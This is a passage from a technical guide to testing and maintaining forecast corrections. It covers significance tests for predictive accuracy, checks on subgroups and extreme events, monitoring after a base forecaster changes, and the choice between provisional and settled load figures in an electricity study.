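$$\sqrt{\frac{P + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/P}{P}},$$

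where $h$ is the horizon, and takes the threshold from a $t$ distribution. Here it shrinks the statistic by 15%, but the false alarm rate was still 11%. A method known as fixed-$b$ brought it down to 5%. It allows for autocorrelation over more steps and raises the threshold to match, from 1.96 to about 2.44 for 75 forecasts.

A nonsignificant test result doesn't show that a correction is useless. In one of Shin and Schor's simulations with a real difference in accuracy, the fixed-$b$ method, adjusted to a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, found the difference only 13% of the time with 75 one-step forecasts and 81% of the time with 1,000. Strong autocorrelation makes detection even harder. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) describes a simple model that looked clearly more accurate at short horizons than a constant forecast of 2%, but the test mostly found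 no significant difference.

When there is this little evidence, the consequences of being wrong matter more than the 5% threshold. A small, capped average of recent errors may be worth trying without a significant result, because it is easy to add and remove. A neural network needs stronger evidence because someone has to maintain it.

The test can also miss a correction that helps only part of the time. The fluctuation test instead computes the comparison over a moving window. According to *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024), it should be better at detecting a difference confined to part of the record but worse at detecting a constant one, and its false alarm rate becomes unreliable when the window is very short. Plotting the running total of $d_t$ is a simpler check. A steady rise is more reassuring than one that happens entirely in a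 single month.

### Subgroups and extreme events

A correction can lower the overall MSE while making forecasts worse for some groups of users. In Guo's energy data, a correction by world region lowered the overall root mean squared error by 0.17%. It improved the forecasts for 30 of 47 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa but made them worse for 24 of 34 in East Asia and the Pacific. The correction failed the minimum-gain check, so the original forecasts stayed in use. If an effect of this kind were larger, it would be sensible to correct only the regions that gain, then confirm the choice on later data. The groups need to be few and fixed in advance, because some will look better or worse by chance.

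Extreme events need their own check because they are rare and often the most costly. Scoring only the days on which something extreme happened is misleading. Suppose the shop always forecasts 100, and sales are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Adding 10 to every forecast lowers the MSE from 391 to 103 on days when sales exceed 115, but doubles it from 100 to 200 over all days. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) takes its name from this problem.

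It is safer to select cases by something known when the forecast came out, such as a storm warning or an unusually high forecast. The results should include the number of events, because a handful can't settle the question. Significance tests may even favour the worse forecast. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) examines prediction intervals that outcomes should rarely fall outside. Because there are so few misses, the Diebold–Mariano test mostly compares the widths of the intervals. In a simulation with 250 forecasts and intervals designed to miss 1% of outcomes, it favoured the narrower interval in 12% of samples. For the two large storm surges in the Norwegian study, describing each event was more informative than any test would have been.

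### Keeping the correction up to date

A correction that passes the test still needs monitoring, since the pattern may reverse as soon as the next day. The backtest can continue in live use by scoring both the original and corrected forecasts. That requires storing every original forecast with its origin, its horizon and the version of the forecaster that produced it. If the database keeps only the corrected forecasts, nobody can tell whether the correction still helps, and an average of recent errors may use the errors of the corrected forecasts instead of the originals.

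When the base forecaster changes, its old errors may not predict its new ones. If the supplier fixes forecasts that were 5 units too low, a correction that averages the last 20 errors still adds 5 at first. The corrected forecasts are then 5 units too high, and they are still 2.5 too high after ten new errors. If the supplier announces the change, it is better to switch off the correction and start a new record of errors. The supplier may be able to run the new version on past dates to begin that record, as long as the new version wasn't trained on those dates. If nobody announces the change, a sudden shift in the errors of the uncorrected forecasts may be the only sign.

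A residual model and any rule that decides when to use it need refitting on the errors of the new version of the base forecaster. Xie and colleagues advise recalibrating CRC on a new validation period after a change of base forecaster or a large shift in the data. The new correction should then pass the acceptance test before it is used.

### Learning from the right version of the outcome

The corrector should learn from the same version of the outcome that people will use to judge the forecast. The load study shows how much this matters. The table gives the change in MSE when Kim and colleagues judged the forecasts on the settled load figures, which come out up to three months after the provisional ones. The last column gives the results for a simple alternative, which multiplies each forecast by the average past ratio of settled to provisional load for that hour of the day.

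| Zone | Gap between versions | Gate, learning from provisional | Gate, learning from settled after 30 days | Fixed hourly ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6% | −53% | −47% | +33% |
| Portugal | 2.2% | −0.1% | −9% | −13% |
| Croatia | 2.6% | −0.6% | −16% | −4% |
| Belgium | 3.2% | +0.2% | −6.5% | −9% |
| Denmark | 3.9% | +0.4% | −11% | +66% |
| Germany | 5.9% | −25% | −44% | −39% |
| Italy | 9.4% | +6% | −50% | −82% |

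In Italy, the settled load is about 9% higher than the provisional load. A gate trained on provisional figures improved the forecasts by 10% measured against those figures, but made them 6% worse measured against the settled ones. Changing the weights can't fix this. If every outcome rises by $b$, so does each candidate's error, and because the weights sum to one, the combined forecast's error rises by $b$ too.

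Learning from the settled figures improved the forecasts in all seven zones, even with a 30-day delay. Much of the gain in zones such as Italy probably comes from converting one measure of load into another, not from forecasting demand better. The fixed ratio does only that conversion, and in Italy it easily beat the gate. In Denmark, the ratio changed by three percentage points between the fitting period and the test, which raised the error of an already accurate forecast by 66%.

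If the correction takes recent outcomes as inputs, the backtest should give it the provisional figures that were available at the time, even when the settled figures determine the score. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine learning with a traditional economic model of inflation, measures the effect of this choice. It runs each model on the data available at the time and again on revised data, then applies the Diebold–Mariano test to the two sets of errors.

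Waiting 30 days for settled figures reduced the gate's improvement by 6 to 18 percentage points in Hungary, Germany and Italy, compared with receiving them immediately. Kim and colleagues could not run the method with the full three-month delay, because the warm start alone would have used 291 of the 297 days of held-out data. In Hungary, where the provisional and settled figures differ by only 0.6%, learning from the provisional figures worked better than waiting.
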